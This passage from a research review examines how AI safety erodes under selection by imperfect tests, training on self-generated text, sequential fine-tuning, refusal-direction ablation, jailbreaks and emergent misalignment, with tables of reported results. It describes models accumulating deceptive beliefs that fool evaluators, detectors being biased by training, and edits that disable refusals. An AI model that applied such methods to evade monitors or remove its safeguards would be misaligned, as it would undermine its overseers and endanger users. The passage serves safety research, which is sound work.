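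How soon misalignment levels off depends heavily on the starting population. It levels off early when many agents hardly ever drift. When Clymer and colleagues made such agents rarer, far more undetectable misalignment built up before the slowdown. A single model that developers fine-tune repeatedly has no steadier alternatives to replace it, so it would not benefit from the slowdown unless developers compared several candidates and kept the most stable.

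A second toy model replaces the population with gradient descent on four numbers: capability, alignment, and the bias and noise of a misalignment detector. Training rewards capability and a good rating from the detector, with an occasional small push away from alignment. The detector increasingly overrated the model, which allowed misalignment to accumulate. This happened even with a noiseless detector, because each correction slightly improved alignment but also made the detector slightly less reliable. When Clymer and colleagues added a large enough penalty for biasing the detector, the model stayed aligned. Whether a real model would drift this way therefore depends largely on whether it can evade a detector without becoming worse at its tasks.

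They conclude that the hypothesis is "probably false, at least with respect to current LLM agents". DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained to be harmless or honest, yet its written reasoning appears mostly benign. Most misalignment they have seen resembles characters from the pre-training data or behaviour that training rewarded, not goals that a model acquired by chance. Their own small fine-tuning test was inconclusive, and they leave the question open for more capable systems. Their conclusion is about hidden, goal-directed misalignment, so it is compatible with the loss of refusals that ordinary fine-tuning causes.

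### Selection by an imperfect test

In the 10,000-agent model, a test either detects a flaw or misses it completely. Eicher instead simulates tests whose errors vary in degree. Each model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has a test signal (its effect on the model's alignment score) and a true value (its effect on the world). A deceptive belief has a positive signal and a negative value. Models with higher scores leave more descendants.

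The correlation ρ between signal and value measures how good the test is. In the simplest version, the share of deceptive beliefs in the starting pool is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π,

which is 25% for a worthless test (ρ = 0), about 10% for ρ = 0.8, and zero for a perfect test. Selection with the worthless test raised the share to about 35%, averaged over 50 runs. Average true value ended at −0.03 with the worthless test and at 0.40 with the perfect one. The final test scores hardly differed, staying between 0.39 and 0.43 over the whole range of ρ. A developer who looked only at scores could not have told a worthless test from a perfect one.

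Stronger selection did not help much either. Over the full range of selection strengths, true value stayed between 0.17 and 0.23, and the deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21%. Stronger selection mainly brought the population to its final state sooner.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: beneficial, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the pool, about 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Some of this increase may come from how Eicher counts deceptive beliefs, since the neutral cluster can also contain beliefs with a positive signal and a negative value.

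Mutation, which swaps some of a new model's beliefs for others from the pool, widened the gap between test score and true value. Under strong selection, it raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. True value was slightly negative and fell from −0.058 to −0.083 as selection grew stronger. As in the T7 virus, mutation also supplied improvements, in this case new ways to score well. The setup partly guarantees this result, because the beneficial and deceptive clusters have the same average signal and the test does not distinguish them.

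Changing the test had mixed effects. When evaluators replaced questions to target common deceptive beliefs, true value was 0.060 lower than with a fixed test. When the correlation between signal and value improved over time, the deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points, but the test score also fell, by 0.101. Combining both changes with mutation raised true value by 0.122 and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points, with no detectable loss in score. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The simulated beliefs are also independent and have additive effects, which is probably not true of real dispositions.

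Harris reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for AIs that design their successors. If deceiving evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive success on top of its real capability, selection favours both deception and capability. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would work better for coding than for honesty or flattery, which are hard to score objectively.

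Harris also shows that selection need not increase fitness when designers choose each change deliberately. In the simplest counterexample, every AI designs a single successor that is less fit than itself. But fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Developers can do something similar by saving checkpoints, although this preserves whatever the fitness measure rewards.

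### Training on text that models wrote

When models learn from text that earlier models wrote, there may be no test at all. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves what happens to simple models that predict each word from the few before it. If a new model's text replaces the old text without any filtering, the frequencies of single words follow the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift. A rare word's expected share does not change, but in a batch of M words, a word with frequency p is missing with probability

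(1 − p)^M.

In a batch of 120,000 words, a word that normally appears once in 100,000 has a 30% chance of being absent. For a word that appears once in a million, the chance is 89%. If the new batch replaces all the earlier data, an absent word never returns. A safe response that a model rarely needs to give could disappear from its training data in the same way.

Filtering changes the outcome only if the filter applies its own standard. Riis compares publishing whatever the models tend to write with selecting text for quality, correctness or novelty. Without such selection, the text gradually loses all structure that a short-memory model could not produce by itself. Selection can preserve deeper structure indefinitely, provided that the standard requires such structure and the filter favours better text by degrees rather than applying a sharp cut-off. Riis does not claim that modern language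 models follow the paper's equations exactly.

Filtering can also do harm. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned an image generator on pictures it had generated in the previous round. Quality fell severely on all four datasets within six rounds. The biggest factor was a setting that controls how closely pictures follow their prompts. Low values caused blur, high values caused garish colours and repeated patterns, and intermediate values slowed the decline.

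Yoon and colleagues explain this using the genetics of traits such as height. In their model, the setting acts like a breeder who discards one end of the distribution every generation, so a trait's average moves by a constant amount per round while its variance levels off. Unlike genetic drift, this pushes the trait in a consistent direction, even though nobody intended the setting to select for anything.

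An outside filter seems to protect mainly the properties it checks. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), outside filters kept the code written by self-trained models executable. They also delayed the decline in the models' ability to solve problems, but did not prevent it over long runs. Letting the models filter their own code did not reliably stop the decline either.

### Must an isolated system lose its safety?

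In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, stay cut off from outside input and remain safe at the same time. They measure safety by the KL divergence between an ideal output distribution that reflects human values and the system's actual output distribution.

The argument starts with an isolated system. If each state of the system depends only on the previous one, the data-processing inequality applies, so processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. The system therefore cannot gain information about human values. But the information can stay constant, as when a file is copied exactly, so the inequality does not imply a decline.

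Wang and colleagues get a decline by adding finite sampling and an assumption they call "locality of maintenance". If a safe behaviour is rare enough, a round of self-generated data will often contain no example of it. They assume that when the data also contain nothing similar, the behaviour's expected probability shrinks by a fixed proportion, apart from a small remainder.

Even this does not show that safe behaviour declines on average. In Riis's model, a word missing from a batch drops straight to zero, which satisfies the assumption in its most extreme form. Yet the word's expected share stays the same, because batches with too many copies make up for those with none. Rare behaviours do eventually disappear, but this is as true of harmful ones as of safe ones. The argument doesn't explain why safe behaviour should lose more, which is the same gap that Clymer and colleagues found in the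 comparison with a cooling pot.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that training a model on exact samples of its own output gives an expected gradient of zero, so training on self-generated text does not have to change the model systematically. They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 questions. Under a standard procedure, accuracy on separate questions fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how uncertain it is about each word, fell by 60% over four rounds. Accuracy on the fifth of answers it was most confident about dropped from 87% to 80%.

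Training twice on each answer and excluding unlikely words when generating answers, both common choices, caused most of the drop in entropy. Without them, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later. This result comes from a single run, and the experiment did not measure safety, but it suggests that the damage comes from how developers run the loop and not from isolation itself.

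A system that needs correction may need less of it over time. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model that mixes a share α of outside data into each round, which multiplies its existing error by 1 − α. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., only 1% of the error is left after 99 rounds, even though the share of outside data approaches zero. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., more than half of the error always remains.

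This calculation covers an existing error, with no new damage. In the two-rate balance, every update does new damage, so correction has to continue. With u = 0.02, the intact share at equilibrium is 91% when r is 0.2, 50% when r is 0.02, and 9% when r is 0.002.

Experiments find that self-training systems become less safe. Wang and colleagues ran two systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In the system that used reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of answers to adversarial requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Both systems also became less truthful. Wang and colleagues did not run the same systems with outside feedback, so isolation may not be the cause. Training for a different goal could have weakened safety, as ordinary fine-tuning does. Their examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, show agents endorsing dangerous posts in long threads, but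 do not show how retraining changes weights.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety fell after training on self-generated data in every model tested, and that the losses accumulated as training continued. *SEABench* (2026) argues that this work's comparison of overall safety before and after training did not establish that self-training caused the failures, rather than chance or some other factor.

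Outside checks also have limits. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a classifier that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to its own weights. Ideally, the classifier would accept an unlimited number of good changes over time but only a finite number of harmful ones. Scrivens proves that this is impossible if good and harmful changes partly resemble each other and the allowed risk at step n shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵖ, with p above 1. If the classifier may accept only one in a million harmful changes, and its measurements of good and harmful changes differ on average by one standard deviation, it would accept only about one in 11,500 good changes.

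A system can avoid this limit by accepting only changes that it can prove safe. When Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, a small language model, the method accepted 35% of safe changes, although its guarantee relied on estimated constants. The theorem also assumes that each harmful change is permanent, whereas under mutation-selection balance developers would keep repairing them.

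## Experiments on safety loss over successive fine-tuning runs

The two-rate balance needs a value for u, the fraction of intact behaviour that an update breaks. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported early measurements in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instruction data, gave each model 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama.

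Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and on every harmless dataset. A single u for all behaviours therefore averages over differences in how easily they break.

Later studies found the same effect in other models. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates in Llama-2 and Mistral after training on maths, sentiment classification or code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B lost substantial safety after training on school maths problems, though less than after training on harmful data. In Kaplan's tests, training on correct medical advice cut refusals by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B, a recent model.

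The size of the effect is less settled. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that most teams run each experiment once, with one combination of settings, and that their results can conflict. For example, Qi and colleagues found slightly less harm after five passes through the data than after one, while another team found that harm increased with more passes.

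### Five domains in sequence

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how safety changed as they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code. They made three passes over 5,000 examples in each domain and repeated each sequence with five random seeds. Their safety score is the average of three percentages: refusals of harmful requests, truthful answers on the TruthfulQA test, and 100 minus a measure of social bias.

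They compared their own method with unprotected LoRA training and six other defences:

| Method | How it works | Safety, Llama | Safety, Mistral | Task score, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | | 91.4 | 88.7 | 38.2 |
| No protection | Plain LoRA training | 43.6 | 39.2 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | Keeps each domain's weight changes at right angles to earlier ones | 48.7 | – | 60.1 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks | 52.1 | 48.8 | 59.4 |
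| Vaccine | Trains the model beforehand to withstand disturbance | 58.9 | – | 58.6 |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the finished changes onto safer directions | 61.3 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Interleaving | Mixes 10% safety data into each domain | 64.8 | 61.2 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | Removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with safety | 67.4 | 63.8 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | Combines protected directions, monitoring and repair | 85.2 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

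*Scores after all three domains, from* Guo and colleagues*.*

The first of SafeAnchor's three parts finds the weight changes that matter for safety. It uses 500 prompts with good answers to calculate which directions of change most affect the probability of those answers. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the variation, although each layer has 131,072 added weights. After fine-tuning on each domain, the method repeats the calculation and merges the new directions with the old ones.

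The next part changes the training itself. It replaces each task gradient g with

g − (1 − α)Πg,

where Πg is the part of the gradient that points along the protected directions. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 0 in the layers that matter most for safety. Removing Πg completely gave a safety score of 79.6 and a task score of 58.3. Letting some of it through in less important layers improved both, to 82.4 and 60.8. A small penalty for changing the model's answers to the safety prompts added another 1.3 points of safety.

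The last part tests the model on 200 harmful requests after training on each domain. If refusals have fallen by more than 5%, it trains the model for 200 steps on a mixture of safety and domain data. This added 1.5 points.

These repairs give a rough value for the restoring rate, r. The monitor triggered three repairs in 15 domain adaptations of Llama. The safety score had fallen from 91.4 to about 86.2 before these repairs, which raised it to 88.9, restoring about half of the loss. Training four times as long raised it only to 89.2 and reduced task performance more. The estimate comes from small losses in a model that the other two parts were already protecting, so a badly damaged model could recover at a different rate.

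### The erosion rate without protection

If every domain removed the same proportion of Llama's remaining safety score, a fall from 91.4 to 43.6 over three domains would mean

u = 1 − (43.6/91.4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.22.

The same calculation gives 0.24 for Mistral. With u = 0.22 and r = 0.5, the two-rate balance would keep about 70% of behaviour intact.

Guo and colleagues later added finance and science to the Llama sequence, so there are five steps to compare with the constant rate:

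| After training on | No protection | Share of remaining score lost | Constant 22% loss | Interleaving | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.4 | | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 14% | 71.4 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 21% | 55.8 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 29% | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 25% | 34.1 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 24% | 26.6 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

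*Safety scores of Llama-2-7B-Chat from* Guo and colleagues*; the third and fourth columns follow from them by calculation.*

The unprotected model lost safety slowly at first and then faster. Earlier damage may have made later damage easier, or code may do more damage than medicine. Guo and colleagues ran all six orders of the first three domains, and the final unprotected scores ranged only from 40.5 to 44.9, about what differences between seeds would produce. This matches the prediction that order should not matter without upkeep. It also fits the second explanation, because fixed losses of 14%, 21% and 29% compound to the same total in any order. Scores after the first domain in each order would distinguish the two explanations. If code caused a 29% loss even when it came first, the acceleration in the table would only reflect the order of the domains.

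In Guo and colleagues' results, fine-tuning sequences ending in medicine had the lowest safety scores, both with and without protection. This does not fully support their suggestion that sequences ending in code finish slightly less safe.

The estimate of u is also uncertain because the composite score cannot fall to zero in practice. A model that never refused would still earn points for truthful and unbiased answers. Guo and colleagues attribute the slower losses after code to a floor, which they put at about 20 for the refusal component. If the whole composite had a floor of 20, the successive steps would remove 18%, 29%, 43%, 46% and 61% of the remaining score above that floor, and the average over the first three domains would be 31% instead of 22%. The rate of loss rises over those three domains with or without a floor, but whether it then steadies or keeps rising depends on where the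 floor is.

The protected sequences test another prediction, that safe behaviour should settle at a stable level under steady upkeep. With interleaved safety data, each domain removed 10–12% of the remaining score, with no sign of settling after five domains. The safety data seem to have halved the damage rather than repaired what earlier domains had broken. SafeAnchor lost about two points per domain throughout. Its monitor checks only refusals, so it would not respond if the model became less truthful or more biased.

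### Elasticity

Random damage does not explain why fine-tuning on maths, medicine and law would all push a model towards unsafe answers. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation they call elasticity, which is the tendency of a model under further training to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a data compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. They consider a model trained on a huge pre-training dataset, then a much smaller alignment dataset, and then a little new data. The new data make the model worse at compressing both earlier datasets. Under the paper's assumptions, the decline on each is inversely proportional to its size. If the pre-training data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the model gets worse on the alignment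 data roughly a thousand times faster. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further.

The theorem concerns a model trained on all three datasets together, so it does not apply directly to continual fine-tuning, where the earlier data are no longer present. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical weakness.

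One of their experiments tested whether a fine-tuned model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. They saved three checkpoints from a fine-tuning run, then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. In all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets, error was lower when the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the result may only reflect that the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

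Another experiment is harder to reconcile with a fixed u, because under constant proportional loss a model that starts safer than another must stay safer. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe than the others. Safety dropped steeply at first and then levelled off. Both effects were more pronounced in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training.

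If elasticity is right, the damage is more like a pull towards one particular state than like mutation with no preferred outcome, and the pull weakens as the model gets closer to that state. Extra alignment training would then give less protection than the two-rate balance implies. But these models were trained on unsafe examples, which teach unsafe behaviour whether or not there is any pull from pre-training, so a fair test needs harmless data.

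### Which examples do the damage

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured how large a gradient each example in Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, produced in an aligned model. They then trained copies of the model on 3,000 examples chosen in three ways. In Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest-gradient examples, to 12.7% with random ones, and to 5.8% with those whose gradients were closest to the median size. The ranking was the same in Llama-3.1-8B.

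Training on the largest-gradient examples also moved the models towards their pre-trained versions. Qwen's outputs then had a KL divergence of 0.14 from those of the pre-trained model and 0.25 from those of the aligned one. After training on median examples, the divergences were 0.18 and 0.17. Elasticity predicts this shift, although KL divergence also counts changes in style. Evidence from the weights is weaker. Large gradients pointed slightly more towards the pre-trained weights in parts of the final layer, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, but not in the middle layers. Bach and colleagues call this support preliminary.

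These examples seem to be harmful because of their form. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 55 for median examples, and many were classifications or brief factual answers. An aligned model tends to write at length, so a one-word target requires a large correction. In a longer sequence of tasks, limiting the size of each gradient step lowered the average attack success rate in Qwen2.5 only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Training only on median examples lowered it to 10.2% but took about 50% more training time. The content of the correction therefore matters more than its size. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmless examples also weakened safety when their internal representations resembled those of harmful data.

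Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B during training on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. They defined a "danger" direction as the change in weights caused by training on harmful data, and a "safety" direction as the change caused by further safety training. The harmless training moved the weights steadily in the danger direction but hardly at all along the safety direction. If it were simply undoing the model's safety training, one might expect the weights to move backwards along the safety direction. However, the harmful and harmless runs both used supervised fine-tuning, while the safety run used preference optimisation, so some of the movement in the danger direction may come from the training method rather than from danger.

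Wang and colleagues also score each example by how far it would move the weights towards danger and away from safety. Without a correction for gradient size, short answers scored high even when they did no more damage than longer ones. Short answers are probably a common source of damage in Dolly, but not a reliable sign of it in general.

### Longer sequences on newer models

In their longer sequence, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models on Dolly, maths problems, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Without protection, the attack success rate averaged over the four stages was 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B. If loss were proportional, u would be about 17%, 21% and 7%. Qwen3 is the newest of the three and lost the least, but one small model is not enough to show that newer models lose less safety.

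Methods also ranked differently from one model to another. EWC, the penalty on changes to important weights, cut the average rate in Qwen2.5 to 17.4% but left Llama at 40.2%. Keeping only the examples with the smallest gradients gave the lowest rate in all three models, between 3.0% and 13.3%. Keeping only median examples came second, with rates between 6.0% and 18.3%, but the resulting models scored 0.8 to 1.9 points higher on the tasks.

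Task order had a much larger effect than in SafeAnchor. When Llama trained on a random fifth of each dataset, its average attack success rate was 31.9% with maths before medicine and 7.8% with medicine before maths. If each task broke a fixed share of intact refusals, reordering the tasks could not produce that large a difference. With only three seeds, the difference could be due to chance, but the other defences that Bach and colleagues retested also had much lower rates with medicine before maths. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) also compares all six orders of three tasks.

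The models that Bach and colleagues trained scored around 38 to 43% on TruthfulQA, which also raises a question about SafeAnchor's scores. To start with a composite of 91.4, Llama-2 would have needed at least 74% on TruthfulQA, even if it refused every harmful request and showed no bias. The two teams may score the test differently, but SafeAnchor's composite is more useful for comparing methods than for estimating what share of safe behaviour remains.

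### Larger models and reinforcement learning

The type of training also changes u. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Across five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose by 25 percentage points on average after supervised fine-tuning and fell by 3 points after reinforcement learning.

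In this theory, the training makes a line of reasoning more likely if it tends to produce correct answers. Average safety stays the same as long as safe and unsafe reasoning are equally likely to be correct. This condition is plausible for arithmetic, but it would fail for a task where ignoring a safety rule helps a model succeed.

The 3-point improvement is misleading for anyone who starts with a safe model, because it includes Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has little safety to lose. On the largest set of requests, this model gave harmful answers 63% of the time before reinforcement learning and between 38% and 53% afterwards. Models that already had instruction training got worse. At 7 billion weights, the rate of harmful answers rose from 14.3% to 14.9% after training on code and to 17.1% after training on maths. At 32 billion weights, maths training raised the rate from 9.9% to 15.7%, more than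 sampling error is likely to explain.

Supervised training still reduced safety much more. Two maths models built from the same 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 27.5% and 50.3% of the time. Other teams had trained them on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

### The shape of the loss

Counting every answer that a test did not mark as harmful as intact behaviour gives a rough u for single updates:

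| Update | Model | Estimated u |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16% |
| Dolly, largest-gradient examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 17% |
| Dolly, random examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 11% |
| Dolly, median examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 4% |
| Supervised maths reasoning, two models | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 20% and 45% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 6% |
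| Reinforcement learning on maths | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% |
| Reinforcement learning on code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1% |

*Calculated from results in* Qi and colleagues*,* Bach and colleagues *and* Cho and colleagues*. The tests and graders differ.*

A typical u for unprotected supervised fine-tuning is therefore between 10% and 30%. Choosing different examples from the same dataset can change it fourfold, so u is at least as much a property of the update as of the model.

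u also changes as damage accumulates. In the run that Wang and colleagues followed, the weights covered most of their distance towards danger while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. Bach and colleagues describe a similar pattern from work by ShengYun Peng and others, who changed aligned models' weights in random directions. Safety hardly changed up to a certain distance and then collapsed. This pattern is closer to Eigen's error threshold than to gradual decline, and it is qualitatively consistent with the theory in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, where damage starts slowly and grows rapidly.

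The levelling-off that Ji and colleagues found could be part of the same curve, with safety holding at first, then falling quickly, then flattening once there is little left to lose. Their unsafe examples may have pushed the models past the first stage almost at once, while harmless data take longer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism that directs harmful requests to a refusal, which could explain a sudden fall.

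The evidence favours safety loss that accelerates and then levels off over loss at a constant proportional rate. However, only SafeAnchor reports scores after each of several updates, and differences between its domains could explain the early acceleration. A developer who assumed a constant rate from the first update would have underestimated the loss in SafeAnchor's unprotected Llama. The model lost 14% of its safety score in the first domain. At that rate, it would have scored 57 after the third domain, code, but it scored 44.

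## Evidence from inside models on whether safe behaviours are lost together

Safety sometimes holds steady during fine-tuning and then collapses, as it did in Qwen3-8B. One explanation is that many refusals depend on the same internal mechanism. Researchers have looked for such mechanisms in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. They have also tested how much training in one area changes behaviour in others.

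### Refusal directions

The activations at one layer form a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in this space for each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, by subtracting the average activations for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. When they erased that direction from the activations, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests; Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

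A small permanent edit to the weights has the same effect as erasing the direction. After this edit, Qwen 7B complied with 79% of the harmful requests in a standard test, up from 7%. Llama-2 7B complied with 80%, but with only 23% when it received its usual written safety instructions. Refusal in Llama therefore did not depend entirely on that one direction.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, later sorted refusals into 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, and requests too vague to answer. They calculated a direction for each category in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma, the directions were related but distinct, with a cosine similarity between pairs of typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular). Adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly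 everything, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal.

Removing directions is a better guide to what an update could destroy. Across harmful requests from all 11 categories, removing the direction for a single category turned a median of 7% of refusals into answers in Qwen, 20% in Llama and 1% in Gemma. Removing one direction calculated from a mixture of all the categories turned 87%, 70% and 81% of refusals into answers. A single change can therefore disable most refusals, but damage to one category need not do so. The size of the effect also depends on the type of request tested. In another comparison, removing the general safety direction suppressed refusals across related safety categories, but the models still refused 30 to 50% of vague or impossible requests.

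Joad and colleagues explain this pattern using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. A small core of features is active in all types of refusal, while many others are active in only one or a few. They also cite work by Prakash and others on backup features that stay inactive until earlier refusal features fail. With such backups, a model could be damaged with little visible change until the backups failed too, which would fit the sudden collapses in fine-tuning experiments.

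Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and others in which jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, suppressed a model's refusal of a request, but the model still represented the request as harmful. If fine-tuning similarly breaks only the link between recognition and refusal, a model could quickly relearn to refuse because it would not have to relearn what is harmful.

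Refusing for safety also differs from admitting ignorance, a behaviour closer to honesty. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two in 213 matched sets of prompts. At every layer, activations for the two kinds of refusal were less alike than those for matched prompts that the models should answer. An update could therefore weaken one kind of refusal more than the other.

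### The first few tokens

Refusals also share a weak point in the text itself, the first few tokens of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares aligned models with their unaligned counterparts and finds that most of the KL divergence between them falls on those tokens. An unaligned model made to begin with a refusal phrase was about as safe as an aligned one. Safety can fail just as easily if something makes an aligned model begin differently.

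*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) attributes this to three features of training. People usually put a refusal at the start of a reply, so refusals appear there in the training data too. KL penalties discourage changes to the rest of the answer. Because a model writes one token at a time, its opening words strongly influence what follows.

A dataset that changes how answers begin could therefore weaken many unrelated refusals at once. This may partly explain why the short answers in Dolly did so much damage in the experiments by Bach and colleagues, who did not test this explanation.

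*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models as still commonly having shallow alignment, and trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to respond. In the trained model, the divergence spreads across the whole assessment and peaks near the decision. But overwriting the decision could still make replies safer or less safe, so the model still has a switch for safe behaviour, which now comes after more reasoning.

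A model's internal signal that an answer is unsafe seems to persist past the answer's first words. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), this signal grows stronger as the answer continues. Inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer often brings back a refusal. As with jailbreaks, the model has information that its output does not reflect.

### Emergent misalignment

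In early 2025, researchers found that training a model on a narrow bad behaviour could make it behave badly far beyond the training topic. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, or gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. They call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. The educational version also taught the model to write insecure code, so what spread was apparently something about the assistant's intentions.

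In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they trained models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each dataset had 6,000 examples, and the test had 44 questions, most of them unrelated to any given dataset. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment, even though a reward carries little information. They suggest that the model already represents a misaligned character, so training only has to select it.

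They then compared 2.1 million features in GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which removing a small set of persona-related directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to an untouched model produced broad misalignment.

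However, misalignment does not spread evenly across behaviours. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 41%, but lowered its score on an honesty test only from 56% to 46%. Strengthening the original model's honesty direction raised that score to 79% but left 24% of answers misaligned. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use activations from before fine-tuning to predict which answers would become misaligned, so some behaviours are more vulnerable than others before fine-tuning begins.

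Refusals may hardly change when a model becomes misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, induced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B but saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests. Kaplan's models refused less after training on correct medical advice but did not become detectably more self-interested. Both results would be hard to explain if a single switch controlled all alignment-relevant behaviour. But the separation is not complete, since *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that features for refusal, empathy and crisis response all weakened in misaligned models.

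### Repair with little data

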